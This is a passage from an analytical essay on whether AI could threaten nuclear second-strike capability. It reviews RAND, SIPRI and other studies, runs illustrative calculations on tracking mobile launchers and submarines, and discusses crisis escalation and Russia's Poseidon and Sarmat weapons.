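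South Asian rivalries form more of a chain. China considers the United States, Russia and India potential adversaries, while India competes with both China and Pakistan. If India improved its sensors to keep up with China, Pakistan would have reason to worry, whatever India intended. An agreement between India and Pakistan alone would therefore not address one of the main reasons for India's programme.

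Boulanin and colleagues make a general version of this point in the final report of June 2020. If a dominant power uses AI to strengthen its nuclear forces, a weaker rival may lose confidence in its deterrent, which makes the relationship less stable. If the weaker state benefits instead, AI could restore mutual vulnerability and make the relationship more stable. With three or more rivals, the same improvement could have both effects at once. They say it is too early to determine AI's overall effect, and they expect nuclear forces to adopt it slowly and steadily. But they warn that investment can do harm before any system works, because a government that sees a rival spending money on AI, even for purposes unrelated to nuclear weapons, may fear for its future ability to retaliate.

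In the report's best-known conclusion, Boulanin and colleagues find it hard to imagine how AI alone could be "the determining trigger" of nuclear use in the political circumstances of 2020. They consider tension between states, lack of communication and poor signalling at least as important. In SIPRI's press release, *Recent advances in artificial intelligence contribute to nuclear risk*, Saalman leaves out "alone" and says AI technologies are unlikely to be the trigger, because they are "enablers".

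The conclusion is less reassuring than it may sound. Geist and Lohn had not claimed that AI would start a war without a political crisis, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe's structural perspective implies that a factor can make every crisis more dangerous without triggering any of them.

### Eight countries in tables

Workshops cannot reveal what states are building, so Boulanin and colleagues also collected published information about the eight declared nuclear-armed states. For each one they described the government's AI policy and its vision for military use, then tabulated how far AI had entered its "nuclear deterrence architecture". The tables cover early warning and ISR, command and control, weapons delivery, and other uses such as cyberwarfare and physical security.

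The American table has 13 entries. Eleven are research and development projects, one is an undersea drone in production, and only one, the Aegis missile defence system, is deployed. Few concern nuclear weapons directly. Project Maven, for example, analyses surveillance video from counterinsurgency operations. Three entries are hypersonic weapons for which machine learning "may" help with guidance, and the evidence for one of these includes photographs of a prototype under the wing of a B-52 bomber. The table is better read as a list of technologies that could come to matter for nuclear deterrence than as a count of AI systems inside nuclear forces. The AI that the American armed forces already used in 2020 relied on older, hand-written programs rather than recent machine learning.

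The United States was also unusually open. Russia's defence ministry presented a ten-point plan on AI in March 2018, but it covered matters such as laboratories, training and conferences, without indicating how Russia would use AI on military missions. Russia's draft national strategy of 2019 was entirely civilian. Boulanin and colleagues therefore turned to Russian military analysts and to Russia's statements in international talks on autonomous weapons, and used similar sources for China, India and Pakistan. For North Korea, one table lists universities that do AI research.

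Comparing countries on this basis is risky, because a government that publishes more will appear to have adopted more. Boulanin and colleagues believe the United States was the most advanced, which is plausible, but the tables cannot show by how much. The researchers point out that governments keep the important technical details secret and may exaggerate or play down what they announce. AI also takes so many forms that a single description of a country's progress means little.

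The same caution led them to prefer "capability race" to "AI arms race", because states were competing more for skilled people, data and computing power than for numbers of weapons, and private companies were generally ahead. They worried that talk of an arms race could lead governments to start one. Studies of AI and nuclear weapons carry a similar risk, because an official who reads that AI may expose the country's missiles has one more reason to distrust a rival.

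### The reverse question

In *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) asked how a state's lack of confidence in its second-strike capability might affect its use of automation, whereas Geist and Lohn had mainly asked how AI might affect that confidence. They collected no new data, reasoning instead from deterrence theory, past accidents and psychological experiments. They discussed an early draft at a Stanley Foundation workshop in January 2018.

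They answered that a government which trusts its existing forces has little to gain from automation and good reason to avoid accidents, while one that expects to lose its forces or command system in a first strike may accept more risk. It might automate early warning to save time, or put nuclear weapons on uncrewed vehicles that can stay out of reach for longer. Combined with RAND's argument, this produces a loop in which one state automates because it fears another's sensors, and the automation adds new ways for a crisis to go wrong.

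Horowitz and colleagues mostly used "automation" to mean older, rule-based systems. They considered machine learning too immature for nuclear operations and expected cautious bureaucracies to adopt it late. They also thought that automation could prevent accidents and give leaders more time if it was used well.

| Study | Main question | Evidence | Main finding | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
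| Geist and Lohn (RAND, 2018) | Could AI stabilise or destabilise the nuclear balance by 2040? | Three workshops with 16, 19 and 15 participants; earlier RAND modelling | AI could seriously weaken stability, but experts disagree about how | Small, unusually safety-minded groups; no count of opinions |
| Horowitz and colleagues (2019) | How do autonomy and AI affect nuclear stability? | Theory, past cases and published experiments | States unsure of their second strike may accept riskier automation | No systematic comparison of states |
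| Boulanin and colleagues (SIPRI, 2020) | How does the effect of AI differ between regions? | Regional workshops; open sources on eight states | Effects vary by region, and AI alone is unlikely to be the trigger | Governments reveal little about their nuclear forces |

### How far this evidence goes

Expert workshops are good at finding ways something could go wrong and at showing where specialists disagree. The argument in San Francisco about fooling tracking systems is one example, which a report by nuclear experts alone might have missed. But a workshop cannot show how likely a danger is. Participants who "agreed that AI could destabilise" could have put the chance at two per cent or at sixty. RAND could have asked each of them for a probability before and after the discussion to find out how likely they thought this was.

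Outsiders cannot easily check the discussions either. RAND used the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may report what was said but not who said it. The rule encourages officials to speak freely, but readers cannot tell whether a claim about submarines came from someone with experience hunting them. RAND's calculations about destroying mobile launchers are also hard to check because they draw on unpublished research.

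The three studies came from a fairly small circle. Horowitz contributed to SIPRI's first volume as well as to his own study, and the Carnegie Corporation helped to pay for both projects. Horowitz and colleagues cite Geist and Lohn, as do Boulanin and colleagues. These links do not make the studies wrong, but the studies' agreement is weaker evidence than three independent confirmations would be.

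Open sources can show that governments want military AI, which prototypes they have demonstrated, and sometimes how much they plan to spend. But a state that had connected a new AI program to its nuclear command system would have good reason to keep it secret, so these sources cannot rule out that a nuclear force uses AI. Vincent Boulanin acknowledged this limit in SIPRI's press release, calling the answers to when, how and by whom nuclear forces would adopt AI "speculative".

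This had not changed much by 2026. Horowitz writes that it is hard to make even a weak empirical claim about how better algorithms will affect strategic stability. He finds the arguments on both sides logical, but objects that the pessimistic ones often assume militaries will act against their own interest in having weapons that work and that they can control. He still expects insecure states to take greater risks with AI. Russia's undersea drone fits that expectation, but Russia revealed it in 2015, before he and his co-authors made the argument, so it is not an independent test. A proper test would compare how secure governments feel with how much they automate, but governments conceal both.

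The best evidence that the fear is real comes from outside the workshops. Geist and Lohn describe a fierce debate in the Russian military press about how vulnerable the country's nuclear forces are to the United States. Russian analysts therefore took the threat seriously well before any AI system could carry it out. But the fear may not last, as Podvig's MX example suggests, and the debate does not show that a Russian president would act on it in a crisis.

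## Can AI find and destroy the weapons meant for retaliation?

The Russian analysts feared that the United States could find and destroy most of the weapons Russia would need for retaliation. Engineers can check at least part of that fear without knowing how a president would behave in a crisis. It depends on three premises:

1. AI makes hidden weapons easier to detect.
2. An attacker can turn a detection into an accurate strike before the weapon has moved.
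3. Such strikes can destroy enough weapons to put retaliation in doubt.

All three premises have to hold at the same time for every kind of weapon the victim owns, since a state that loses its land-based launchers may still have submarines. AI helps most with the first premise, and more on land than at sea.

### The new era of counterforce

Some analysts already thought counterforce was getting easier before AI became the main worry. In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued that technology was undermining states' ability to hide and protect their arsenals. Their summary of the article for the Belfer Center, *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, describes three ways to protect nuclear weapons: hardening (putting them in silos and bunkers), concealment, and redundancy (having many weapons of several kinds). They argue that greater accuracy has made hardening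 less effective and that remote sensing is making concealment less effective. AI is only one of the technologies they list as adding to these trends, along with missile defence and cyber operations.

They estimate that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90 per cent chance by 2017. The chance rose because submarines knew their own positions better and missile guidance had improved. They conclude that a plausible strike could eliminate even 200 silos. A rough calculation supports this, if each warhead succeeds or fails independently of the others. Two warheads per silo would raise the chance to 99 per cent and leave two silos standing on average, and a third warhead per silo would probably destroy all 200. Silos were therefore vulnerable even without AI, and AI might add a threat to the weapons that depend on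 concealment.

Lieber and Press offer less evidence about mobile missiles than about silos. They note that the American-led coalition had enormous difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles in 1991, and list what the United States has gained since: better radar satellites, drones, autonomous ground sensors, a wider range of intercepted signals and faster data processing. These gains make it plausible that hiding has become harder. But the brief gives no probability for a mobile launcher to compare with the 90 per cent for a silo, and launchers can be harder to hide than before and still escape detection.

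They also expect that the strongest countries will be able to keep their forces safe, but that weaker ones with small arsenals will struggle. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, is less optimistic. She argues that sensors everywhere, combined with the analysis of very large amounts of data, let adversaries reliably detect retaliatory forces, and that even moving missiles and submarines may become vulnerable (Gottemoeller, 2021).

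### Finding a mobile launcher

Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, doubt that AI will end nuclear deterrence. But they described the best case that it will when Luisa Rodriguez interviewed them for the 80,000 Hours podcast in November 2025. Winter-Levy said that finding launchers is in many ways a classic problem of recognising patterns in a large dataset. The United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can digest. China parades its launchers through Beijing, so the United States also has plenty of pictures of them that engineers could use to train software. If that software ruled out most of the countryside, the area an attacker has to search and bombard might shrink by orders of magnitude.

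Horowitz adds that drones could keep watch on launchers while algorithms combined the drones' data with other intelligence quickly enough to track the launchers almost in real time.

Lalwani pointed out that launcher crews can also hide under netting, under bridges and in tunnels, and can drive in short bursts at night or under cloud. The country searching for them has to track every launcher deep inside enemy territory while the enemy tries to blind its sensors.

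The rarity of launchers causes a further difficulty, because even accurate software can raise more false alarms than real ones. Suppose a country has 100 launchers and a million lorries, and the software mistakes one lorry in a thousand for a launcher. It will raise 1,000 false alarms, ten for every real launcher, even if it never misses a launcher. Checking each alarm with a second kind of sensor would remove many of the false ones, which is why advocates emphasise combining sources. Yet as late as 2021, a research proposal in the Stanton Foundation's *2021 Nuclear Security Grant Proposal Example* stated that nobody had comprehensively described whether a group of remote sensors could track such targets over time and in all conditions.

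Bombardment can make up for imperfect tracking. In *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles* (2007), Li Bin of Tsinghua University doubted that a proposed American space radar could track China's DF-31 missiles persistently, but he did not think their survival was guaranteed, partly because the American arsenal was so large.

### Hitting it before it moves

Geist and Lohn report results from a RAND model of this problem that accounts for the limits of sensors and image processing, the weapons' speed and the distance at which they kill. Even an attacker who fires knowing exactly where a launcher is must allow for how far the launcher can drive before the weapon lands. With a flight time of ten minutes, the attacker would need three 475-kiloton W88 warheads, delivered by Trident II missiles, to cover one launcher, or five 100-kiloton W76 warheads. One or two accurate nuclear cruise missiles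 would be enough if the attacker fired them from nearby. At flight times of a few minutes, even conventional munitions could become viable. That matters politically because a threat to use conventional weapons is much easier to believe.

A simple calculation, which is an illustration and not RAND's model, shows why flight time matters as much as recognition. A launcher that can drive at 60 km/h may be anywhere within 10 km of its last known position after ten minutes. If each weapon destroys launchers within 5 km, the attacker needs seven to cover that area, because the circles they cover must overlap to leave no gaps. If the weapon arrives after two minutes, the launcher is within 2 km of its last known position, and one weapon is enough.

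The area where the launcher could be grows with the square of the time it has to move. In this example, one weapon is enough for up to five minutes, after which the number needed rises quickly. The area also grows with the square of the launcher's speed, so doubling the speed quadruples the area. Winter-Levy mentioned faster launchers as one of the low-tech ways to defeat high-tech sensors. Real launchers mostly keep to roads, which helps the attacker because it can ignore the fields and forests between the roads.

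The same arithmetic shows how much AI could help the attacker. Suppose analysts need five minutes to recognise the launcher and pass on its position, and the missile then flies for ten. The launcher has had 15 minutes to move and could be anywhere in an area nine times as large as the weapon covers. Software that did the analysts' work in seconds would reduce that area to about four times what the weapon covers. Better recognition would then gain the attacker almost nothing more, because the remaining delay is the missile's flight time.

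There are two ways to reduce the rest. The attacker can send the missile a new position while it is in the air, so that only the minutes after the last update count, and RAND's chart includes a Minuteman III missile with such an update. Geist and Lohn thought that weapons would still need extremely sophisticated guidance in the last stage of flight to save much ordnance. The alternative is to fire from close by, but a subsonic cruise missile covers only about 15 km a minute, so a flight of two minutes means firing from about 30 km away. For launchers far inside Russia or China, the attacker would need aircraft or drones over the interior, where air defences could shoot them down and their arrival would give the attack away. North Korea is much smaller, and its launchers are never very far from the sea or the border. (An agreement to keep such weapons away from launchers would exploit this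 dependence on distance.)

Geist and Lohn add that even an attacker with weapons already nearby would have only minutes to strike. Horowitz similarly objects that locating a launcher once is not enough, because it moves while someone sends its position to the forces that will strike it. The attacker also has to track and strike the whole force at the same time, across what may be a very large country. Horowitz admits that one can assume real-time tracking and striking, but says this puts a lot of faith in uncertain technologies.

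He makes an exception for a surprise attack in peacetime, when the victim is not actively hiding its weapons. Launchers parked at their bases are almost fixed targets, so an attacker can hit them without sophisticated tracking. 38 North's *Is North Korea Pursuing a “Juche-Oriented” Nuclear Triad?* (2026) likewise describes North Korea's launchers as highly survivable "once dispersed to the field". A government can protect its launchers by sending them out early in a crisis, but its rival may mistake this for preparation to attack.

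### How many would be left?

In another example with invented numbers, an attacker has solved the first two problems well enough to have a 90 per cent chance of destroying each of the victim's 100 launchers. On average, ten launchers survive. The chance of destroying all 100 is 0.9^100, or about one in 38,000.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number surviving out of 100 | Chance that none survives |
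|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | about 0.003% |
| 99% | 1 | about 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | about 90% |

Raising the chance of destroying each launcher from 90 to 99 per cent therefore helps an attacker far more than it might seem to, but even at 99 per cent, at least one launcher will probably survive. To be 90 per cent sure of destroying them all, the attacker needs a chance of about 99.9 per cent for each launcher.

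These figures assume that each strike succeeds or fails independently of the others. In a real attack, many of them would probably succeed or fail together. Netting that the attacker's software could not see through would save every launcher it covered. If the victim detected the attack early, all the launchers might scatter or fire. But an attacker who had broken into the network that sends the launchers their orders might find them all at once.

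In the most extreme case, the attacker's system has a 90 per cent chance of working against every launcher and a 10 per cent chance of working against none. The average number of survivors is still ten, but the chance of destroying the whole force rises from one in 38,000 to nine in ten. The attacker also has a one in ten chance of facing all 100 missiles. Both attackers could truthfully call their system "90 per cent effective", so a single figure for effectiveness is of little use for judging whether an attack would work. An attacker would struggle to learn more before a war, because nobody can rehearse the attack against the real target.

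The third premise requires only that retaliation be in doubt, so it can hold even if an attack would leave some weapons intact. Podvig and the RAND researchers disagreed about how many surviving weapons are enough to deter an attack. For optimists like Podvig, ten missiles are enough. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, from Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies (NIDS), also describes this view. An attacker might hope that missile defences would stop those ten. Lalwani thought American defences would probably work against a single intercontinental missile but that their success rate would fall dramatically against a barrage. Defences therefore matter most when a first strike has left very few missiles, and the attacker in the 99 per cent row has more reason to want them than the attacker in the 90 per cent row.

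### Decoys and deceived machines

The Subversionists at RAND's workshops expected the victim to attack the tracking software as well as move its launchers. Geist and Lohn describe experiments in which researchers changed a picture too slightly for a human to notice, but enough to make an image-recognition program put it in whatever category they chose. This can work without access to the program, so keeping the tracking software secret does not fully protect it. The victim can also corrupt what the program learns by behaving misleadingly for years. For example, it might park its launchers only near a certain type of building in peacetime and avoid such buildings in a war.

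Fooling a reconnaissance system is harder than fooling a program in a laboratory. The researchers could change any pixel in the image, while a launcher's owner can change only the vehicle and its surroundings, and does not know the satellite's viewing angle. Paint that confuses a camera may not affect radar. The owner also has no good way to check whether the trick has worked, since the rival will not reveal that it can still see the launcher. The workshop participants who thought states could rely on these methods were right that machine learning has this weakness, but perhaps too confident that a missile force could exploit it.

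Older methods may be more dependable. Lalwani mentioned covering roads with netting and using decoys, which are vehicles built to look and behave like launchers. She cited work on such countermeasures by Thomas MacDonald, formerly of Carnegie. Decoys work because the attacker has to treat each convincing one as real. If a state put 400 decoys among its 100 launchers, and the attacker used three W88 warheads on each vehicle as in RAND's calculation, the attack would take 1,500 warheads, nearly as many as New START had allowed the United States to deploy. The decoys don't have to carry missiles, but they have to fool several types of sensor, including any that detect radio traffic.

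Edward Geist later developed the case that AI can also help the hider. His book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), which Horowitz cites, argues that AI could thicken the fog of war by making deception more effective, whereas many analysts had expected the fog to clear. For instance, software might coordinate the movements and radio signals of a hundred decoys so that they resemble real units, which would be very laborious for people. This is a serious objection to assuming that progress in AI helps only the searcher, though it does not show which side gains more. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) describes mobile missiles and the efforts to locate them as two systems that evolve together, which seems right. The advantage could shift several times, possibly without either side knowing who had it.

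### Searching for submarines

Submarines are harder to find. Seawater is almost opaque to radar, so navies mainly listen for sound, and only low-frequency sound carries far. The ocean distorts that sound, and both the ocean and commercial shipping add a lot of noise. The submarines are also very quiet. The search area is largest for American submarines, at tens of millions of square kilometres.

Those who expect AI to make submarines easier to find hope to combine many weak clues. Winter-Levy describes a system that would merge sonar data with readings from magnetic detectors, which pick up the way a steel hull disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, and from radar satellites, which might detect the tiny wake a submarine leaves on the surface. Underwater drones would patrol between the fixed sensors. Horowitz mentions sensors at narrow passages such as the one between Greenland, Iceland and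 the United Kingdom. He also mentions Task Force Ocean, an American naval research programme that sought to collect ocean data and train software to track submarines better than people do.

Tom Stefanick of the Brookings Institution explains in *Undersea nuclear forces* (2025) that better processing software cannot fully make up for quieter submarines in a noisier sea. A program set to detect fainter sounds also produces more false alarms, and the noise itself keeps fluctuating. Despite improvements in sonar, the range at which one submarine can hear another seems to be shrinking, and nuclear submarines occasionally collide because neither has heard the other. Navies have therefore come to rely more on active sonar, which sends out a pulse of sound and picks up the echo. But hull coatings can absorb some of the pulse, and the pulse also alerts the submarine's crew that somebody is searching.

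*Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"* (Sanchez, 2026) is the most recent study and the most specific about AI. It examines quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and the use of AI in passive sonar, which only listens. It finds that AI applied to passive sonar is the only new technology that can improve detection. Sanchez considers the improvement evolutionary, and thinks it highly unlikely that a threat to missile submarines will appear in the coming decades.

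A drone that detects a submarine will have trouble reporting it, because radio barely travels under water. The drone can come up and transmit, which takes time and may expose it, or it can send a message by sound, which takes more than a minute to travel 100 km and which the enemy may intercept. Horowitz notes that these drones are also small and have little power, yet must stay quiet and remain at sea for long periods. He believes that even against British or Chinese submarines that must pass through known narrow waters, the task would take so many sensors that it would require advances in batteries and miniature electronics as well as in AI.

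An adversary can also interfere, for example by playing recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker. Russia and China have a further advantage because they keep their missile submarines near home, in protected areas called bastions, where aircraft, ships and attack submarines can threaten anyone who comes looking. Stefanick argues that new sensors and drones will help the defenders of these areas sooner than the intruders, because a network is much easier to install and maintain off one's own coast than off an enemy's. American attack submarines are the best hunters of missile submarines, but their number fell from 96 in the Atlantic and Pacific in 1985 to about 50 in 2022. Stefanick concludes that missile submarines are likely to remain reliable retaliatory forces for at least 20 years.

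The Cold War offers the strongest evidence against too much confidence in the safety of submarines. Lieber and Press write that during some periods the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine on patrol. Winter-Levy agrees that the US Navy was good at this for part of the period from the 1960s to the 1980s, because Soviet submarines were noisy and had to go through narrow passages to reach the open Atlantic, but he adds that the advantage was never enough for a disarming attack on the whole Soviet arsenal. Together, the two accounts show that a submarine's safety depends on its design and on geography, and that a navy that is slow to adapt can lose that safety for years.

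To remove the threat of retaliation, the attacker has to sink every submarine at sea at about the same time. Each may carry as many as 200 warheads, according to Winter-Levy, so one that escapes can do more damage than the ten surviving launchers in the earlier example. This is easier against a small fleet. Britain relies on submarines alone and may have only one on patrol, so an enemy that could track and sink that boat and hit the others in port could destroy the entire force. The argument that submarines are safe is strongest for the United States, which has the least reason to fear losing its ability to retaliate.

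### Sensing since 2020

The biggest change since the RAND and SIPRI studies is the rapidly growing number of sensing satellites. Stefanick says navies must now assume that satellites can detect a submarine in port, in a repair yard or on the surface on its way out. Submarines are therefore most exposed when they leave, and a crisis would give their owners a reason to send them to sea early. Sanchez says more satellites make little difference once the submarines have dived.

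Launchers are more vulnerable because they are always on the surface. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale considers whether they could be found with large groups of radar and optical satellites, unattended ground sensors, intercepted signals and drones. Radar works at night and through cloud, so it weakens one of the standard tactics Lalwani described. More satellites also shorten the gaps between observations, which makes short dashes between hiding places riskier, but they don't help much against tunnels. A state at war could also attack the satellites to open gaps in their coverage, though hundreds of satellites would be harder to blind than the few large ones of the past.

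More frequent images give analysts more work, and better AI should help most with that work. The premise that AI improves detection is therefore stronger on land than it was in 2020. But missile flight times have not changed, and 38 North still judged dispersed launchers to be highly survivable in July 2026.

### Time to adapt

Winter-Levy and Lalwani consider two other ways to prevent retaliation, in case finding the weapons is too difficult. They are sceptical of missile defence because decoys are cheaper than interceptors. They see an attack on NC3 as more promising, and Winter-Levy thought computer intrusion was the most plausible way for AI to contribute. But the deepest command bunkers are about 700 metres underground, and British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister that may tell the captain to retaliate if the country has been destroyed. The attacker also could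 not test its malware on the real network, because a test might look like the start of a war. They conclude that deterrence will probably survive, although AI could still set off an arms race.

Their case depends on the victim having time to respond, and Rodriguez pressed them on this. Lalwani conceded that a very fast acceleration in AI could change the calculation. Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a large lead in AI could make a disarming first strike feasible. The disagreement is therefore partly about how far ahead one country could get, which we can't determine from submarine acoustics or RAND's model.

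A country with a large lead in software would still have to build sensors in the sea and place weapons within a few minutes' flight of its rival's launchers, and the rival could see at least some of these arrive. The rival could respond within weeks by hanging nets over its roads and putting out decoys, but it might need decades to replace submarines that turned out to be too noisy.

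## How doubt about retaliation raises the pressure to escalate

A country that finds its submarines are too noisy may need decades to replace them, and it has to protect itself in the meantime. Its precautions can alarm its rivals, whose reactions can alarm it in turn. The argument that AI raises the risk of nuclear war depends as much on these reactions as on sensors. Governments act on their beliefs about each other's technology, and those beliefs may be wrong.

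### From doubt to dangerous precautions

Suppose a government begins to doubt that enough of its missiles would survive an attack for it to retaliate. Geist and Lohn point out that even if its rival has no intention of attacking, the government cannot be sure of that.

The worried government can send its launchers and submarines out of their bases, build more weapons, prepare to launch under attack, or consider striking first. Any of these may alarm the rival. International relations scholars call this problem the security dilemma, in which what one state does to feel safer makes another feel less safe. Boulanin and colleagues think AI is a difficult case of it. Intelligence agencies can count missiles, but AI is mostly software, whose quality is hard to judge from outside, and it has so many uses that a rival can easily misread its purpose.

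Boulanin and colleagues describe five ways in which an insecure state might react, depending on its money, technology and politics. It might join a race for AI capabilities and, if it is behind, field systems before they are safe. It might instead enlarge or modernise its nuclear arsenal. Russians openly discussed this option after 2014, when the United States announced its Third Offset Strategy, a plan to keep its military lead through new technology such as AI. According to one report that Boulanin and colleagues cite, Russia meant to copy the American approach of the 1950s, which relied on tactical nuclear weapons to make up for the Soviet Union's larger conventional forces.

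An insecure state might also change its doctrine. China and India have promised not to use nuclear weapons first, and several experts at SIPRI's workshops thought that better American targeting and missile defence could lead such countries to drop the promise. One of them added that American advances had not yet had much effect on China's policy. A fourth reaction is to keep weapons on higher alert. In 2020 only Russia and the United States kept weapons ready to launch within minutes. Some participants doubted that fear of AI would persuade any state to raise its alert level unless relations were already getting much worse. The last reaction is to automate the decision to launch. Boulanin and colleagues thought it unlikely that any major power would seriously consider this, but could imagine it tempting North Korea.

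Boulanin and colleagues thought that a rival's investment alone could set off these reactions, although in 2020 they expected the latest advances in AI to take many years, if not decades, to become military capabilities. Reacting this early makes sense for slow purchases, because a government that orders a submarine has to guess what sensors it will face in 30 years, and a rival's research budget is evidence of that.

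The claim fits some of the five reactions better than others. A government worried about the sensors of 2050 has a reason to build more missiles now, but not to put its missiles on alert, because they would still survive an attack today. Investment alone therefore threatens arms race stability much more than crisis stability. The exception would be a government that expected its position only to get worse and decided to fight while it still could.

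### Schelling's reciprocal fear

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Thomas Schelling described how fear of this kind can grow without any new cause. He imagined a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly. But the householder may think the burglar is about to shoot, the burglar may suspect that the householder thinks so, and each further suspicion gives both a stronger reason to fire first. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

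A small calculation shows where second-strike capability comes in. The numbers are invented, and the formula is a simplification for illustration, not Schelling's own model. Let S be the loss a state suffers if its enemy strikes first, and F the loss it suffers from retaliation if it strikes first itself. Let p be the leader's estimate of the probability that the enemy will attack if the state waits. Striking first costs F. Waiting costs S with probability p and nothing otherwise, so the expected cost of waiting is p × S. Striking first looks better when

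p × S > F, which is the same as p > F/S.

Suppose S is 100. If the enemy has a secure second strike, F may be 90, because a state that strikes first suffers nearly as much as one that waits and is hit. The leader would have to be more than 90 per cent sure of an attack before striking first looked better than waiting. If better tracking then allowed the state to destroy most of the enemy's weapons, F might fall to 30, which would lower the threshold to 30 per cent.

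In a crisis, the leader might first put the chance of an enemy attack at 20 per cent. The enemy knows about the tracking system and sends its launchers into the forest to protect them. The leader cannot tell this from preparation for war and raises the estimate to 35 per cent. That changes nothing if the threshold is 90 per cent, but if it is 30 per cent, the enemy's precaution has made attacking first look like the better choice. The enemy's leaders can work this out too, so they have good reason to raise their own estimate.

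Oddly, in this calculation, the state whose missiles are in danger has little reason to launch an all-out first strike. If only one side has the tracking system, only that side's F falls to 30. The state without it would still face full retaliation, so its threshold stays at about 0.9.

Launch under attack makes much more sense for such a state. If the tracker's owner thought there was a 60 per cent chance that the enemy would fire before the warheads landed, the expected loss from striking first would rise from 30 to 66 (0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 30), and the threshold would rise to 0.66. The enemy would restore much of its deterrent without building more missiles, but a false alarm could then start a war.

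The formula leaves out a good deal:

- It assumes that waiting costs nothing if no attack comes, though a leader who waits may have to back down. If backing down costs 10, the threshold becomes (F − 10)/(S − 10), which in the example lowers it from 0.3 to about 0.22.
- It allows only two choices, when leaders can also negotiate, disperse their forces or fire one or two weapons as a warning.
- It takes p as given, although a state's own preparations change what the enemy is likely to do.
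- It uses averages. An F of 30 could mean moderate damage for certain, or a 70 per cent chance of no damage and a 30 per cent chance of losing everything, and most leaders would surely not treat those as equal.
- It ignores the people the attack would kill in other countries.

A larger assumption is that fewer surviving weapons mean a much smaller loss. If Podvig is right that even a small chance of one warhead arriving is a strong deterrent, destroying most of an arsenal might reduce F only from 90 to 80, and the threshold would hardly move. Even the lower threshold of 30 per cent is a very high probability of nuclear attack for a leader to believe in. In ordinary times most leaders would put the probability close to zero, so the lower threshold matters only in a severe crisis. This fits SIPRI's conclusion that AI alone is unlikely to be the trigger.

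### A tracker that nearly works

Every quantity in that calculation is somebody's belief, so a tracker can do harm merely by appearing capable. Geist and Lohn go further, arguing that a "nearly effective" tracker might be even more dangerous than one that works. They explain this only briefly, but their account of crises suggests a reason.

If a tracker worked perfectly and both sides knew it, the weaker state could not retaliate and would probably give way on anything important. The tracker's owner might not even need to make a threat. Geist and Lohn describe this as winning the crisis in advance, and they quote the American naval strategist Alfred Thayer Mahan, who thought force worked best when everyone knew of it and nobody brandished it. This would be bad for the weaker state but would not necessarily lead to war.

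If a tracking system can find most of the weaker state's launchers most of the time, that state still has weapons to fight with but has reason to act quickly. The attacker would also have to hurry, since Geist and Lohn expect it to have only minutes to strike, even with weapons based close by. The weaker state would see those weapons gathering around its borders and might conclude that it had to use its missiles or lose them.

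They describe three ways such a crisis could become nuclear, even if the stronger side threatened only conventional strikes. The weaker state might fire before it lost its weapons, it might retaliate after a disarming strike failed, or somebody might launch by accident.

Their claim needs the word "might" because a perfect tracker could also lead to war. In the threshold calculation, a perfect tracker reduces F to almost nothing, so its owner would have reason to attack on the slightest suspicion. The other government might also choose to fight before the tracker was complete rather than live at its rival's mercy afterwards. Whether a nearly effective tracker is worse than a perfect one therefore depends on how a state behaves once it knows it has lost its deterrent, and no nuclear power has yet been in that position.

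The danger also depends on which side is mistaken. If the rival overestimates the tracker, it may waste money or put its missiles on alert, but the owner knows the truth and has no new reason to attack. If the owner overestimates it, the owner may believe that F is 30 when it is really 90, start a war and lose its cities. Horowitz thinks such overconfidence is most likely when a technology is new, because militaries may believe that AI has given them an advantage in surveillance and take more chances in a crisis. Disappointment may later lead them to trust the technology less than they should, until experience corrects them. Two rivals could easily be at different points in this process, so that one still fears a system the other no longer trusts.

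### Poseidon and Sarmat

Geist and Lohn cite two Russian weapons as evidence that governments react to doubt in these ways. One is Status-6, the nuclear-armed undersea drone that Russia now calls Poseidon. It would leave a submarine in the Arctic, cross the ocean at perhaps 100 km/h and explode off the American coast. A 5,000 km journey would take about two days, which is too slow for a surprise attack on missiles, but Russia could use the drone to retaliate if little else had survived. Geist and Lohn believe the Russians probably intended it for this purpose, while Western observers saw a doomsday weapon.

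The Poseidon drone is still in testing. Vladimir Putin announced a successful test in October 2025, and the Khabarovsk, a submarine designed to carry the drone, was on sea trials in the White Sea by the following August, according to *Russia's doomsday submarine sets sail for the first time* (Nilsen, 2026). El Cronista's *Russia moves forward with tests of the Khabarovsk submarine* reports that the submarine can carry up to six of the drones but that the Russian navy has yet to accept it into service. Experts cited in a Chinese news article, 凤凰网's *核弹头+核动力！“波塞冬”鱼雷将成俄军水下反击王牌* (2026), expect the first Poseidons to go on combat duty before 2030.

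Sarmat, Russia's heavy silo-based missile, is closer to deployment but has a poor test record. It flew successfully in April 2022 and May 2026. Between those tests, one missile exploded in its silo and another probably went out of control just after launch, according to the Vietnamese news site Soha, citing an analysis by the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS) in London. After the May flight, the commander of Russia's missile forces told Putin that the first regiment could have the missile at Uzhur, in Siberia, by the end of the year, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Slates Sarmat ICBM Deployment for Late 2026* (2026).

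Satellite images suggest that Russia may be preparing to deploy its Sarmat nuclear missile (Murdoch, *Russia moves troubled Sarmat nuclear missile toward deployment despite repeated test failures*, 2026). The IISS saw signs of work on a silo in images from June, but a Russian news report notes that such images cannot establish that a missile is ready to fire (Южный федеральный, *IISS*, 2026).

Western strategists generally consider missiles like Sarmat destabilising. Sarmat can carry up to 15 warheads and sits in a silo at a known location. An attacker that fires two warheads at the silo may destroy 15, while Russia could use the same 15 to attack several American silos, so both sides would have a reason to strike first. Russia once planned to give up missiles of this type under START II, a treaty that later lapsed. Geist and Lohn report that Russia hopes to protect the silos with a defensive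 system called Mozyr, which would make incoming warheads explode slightly too far away to destroy them.

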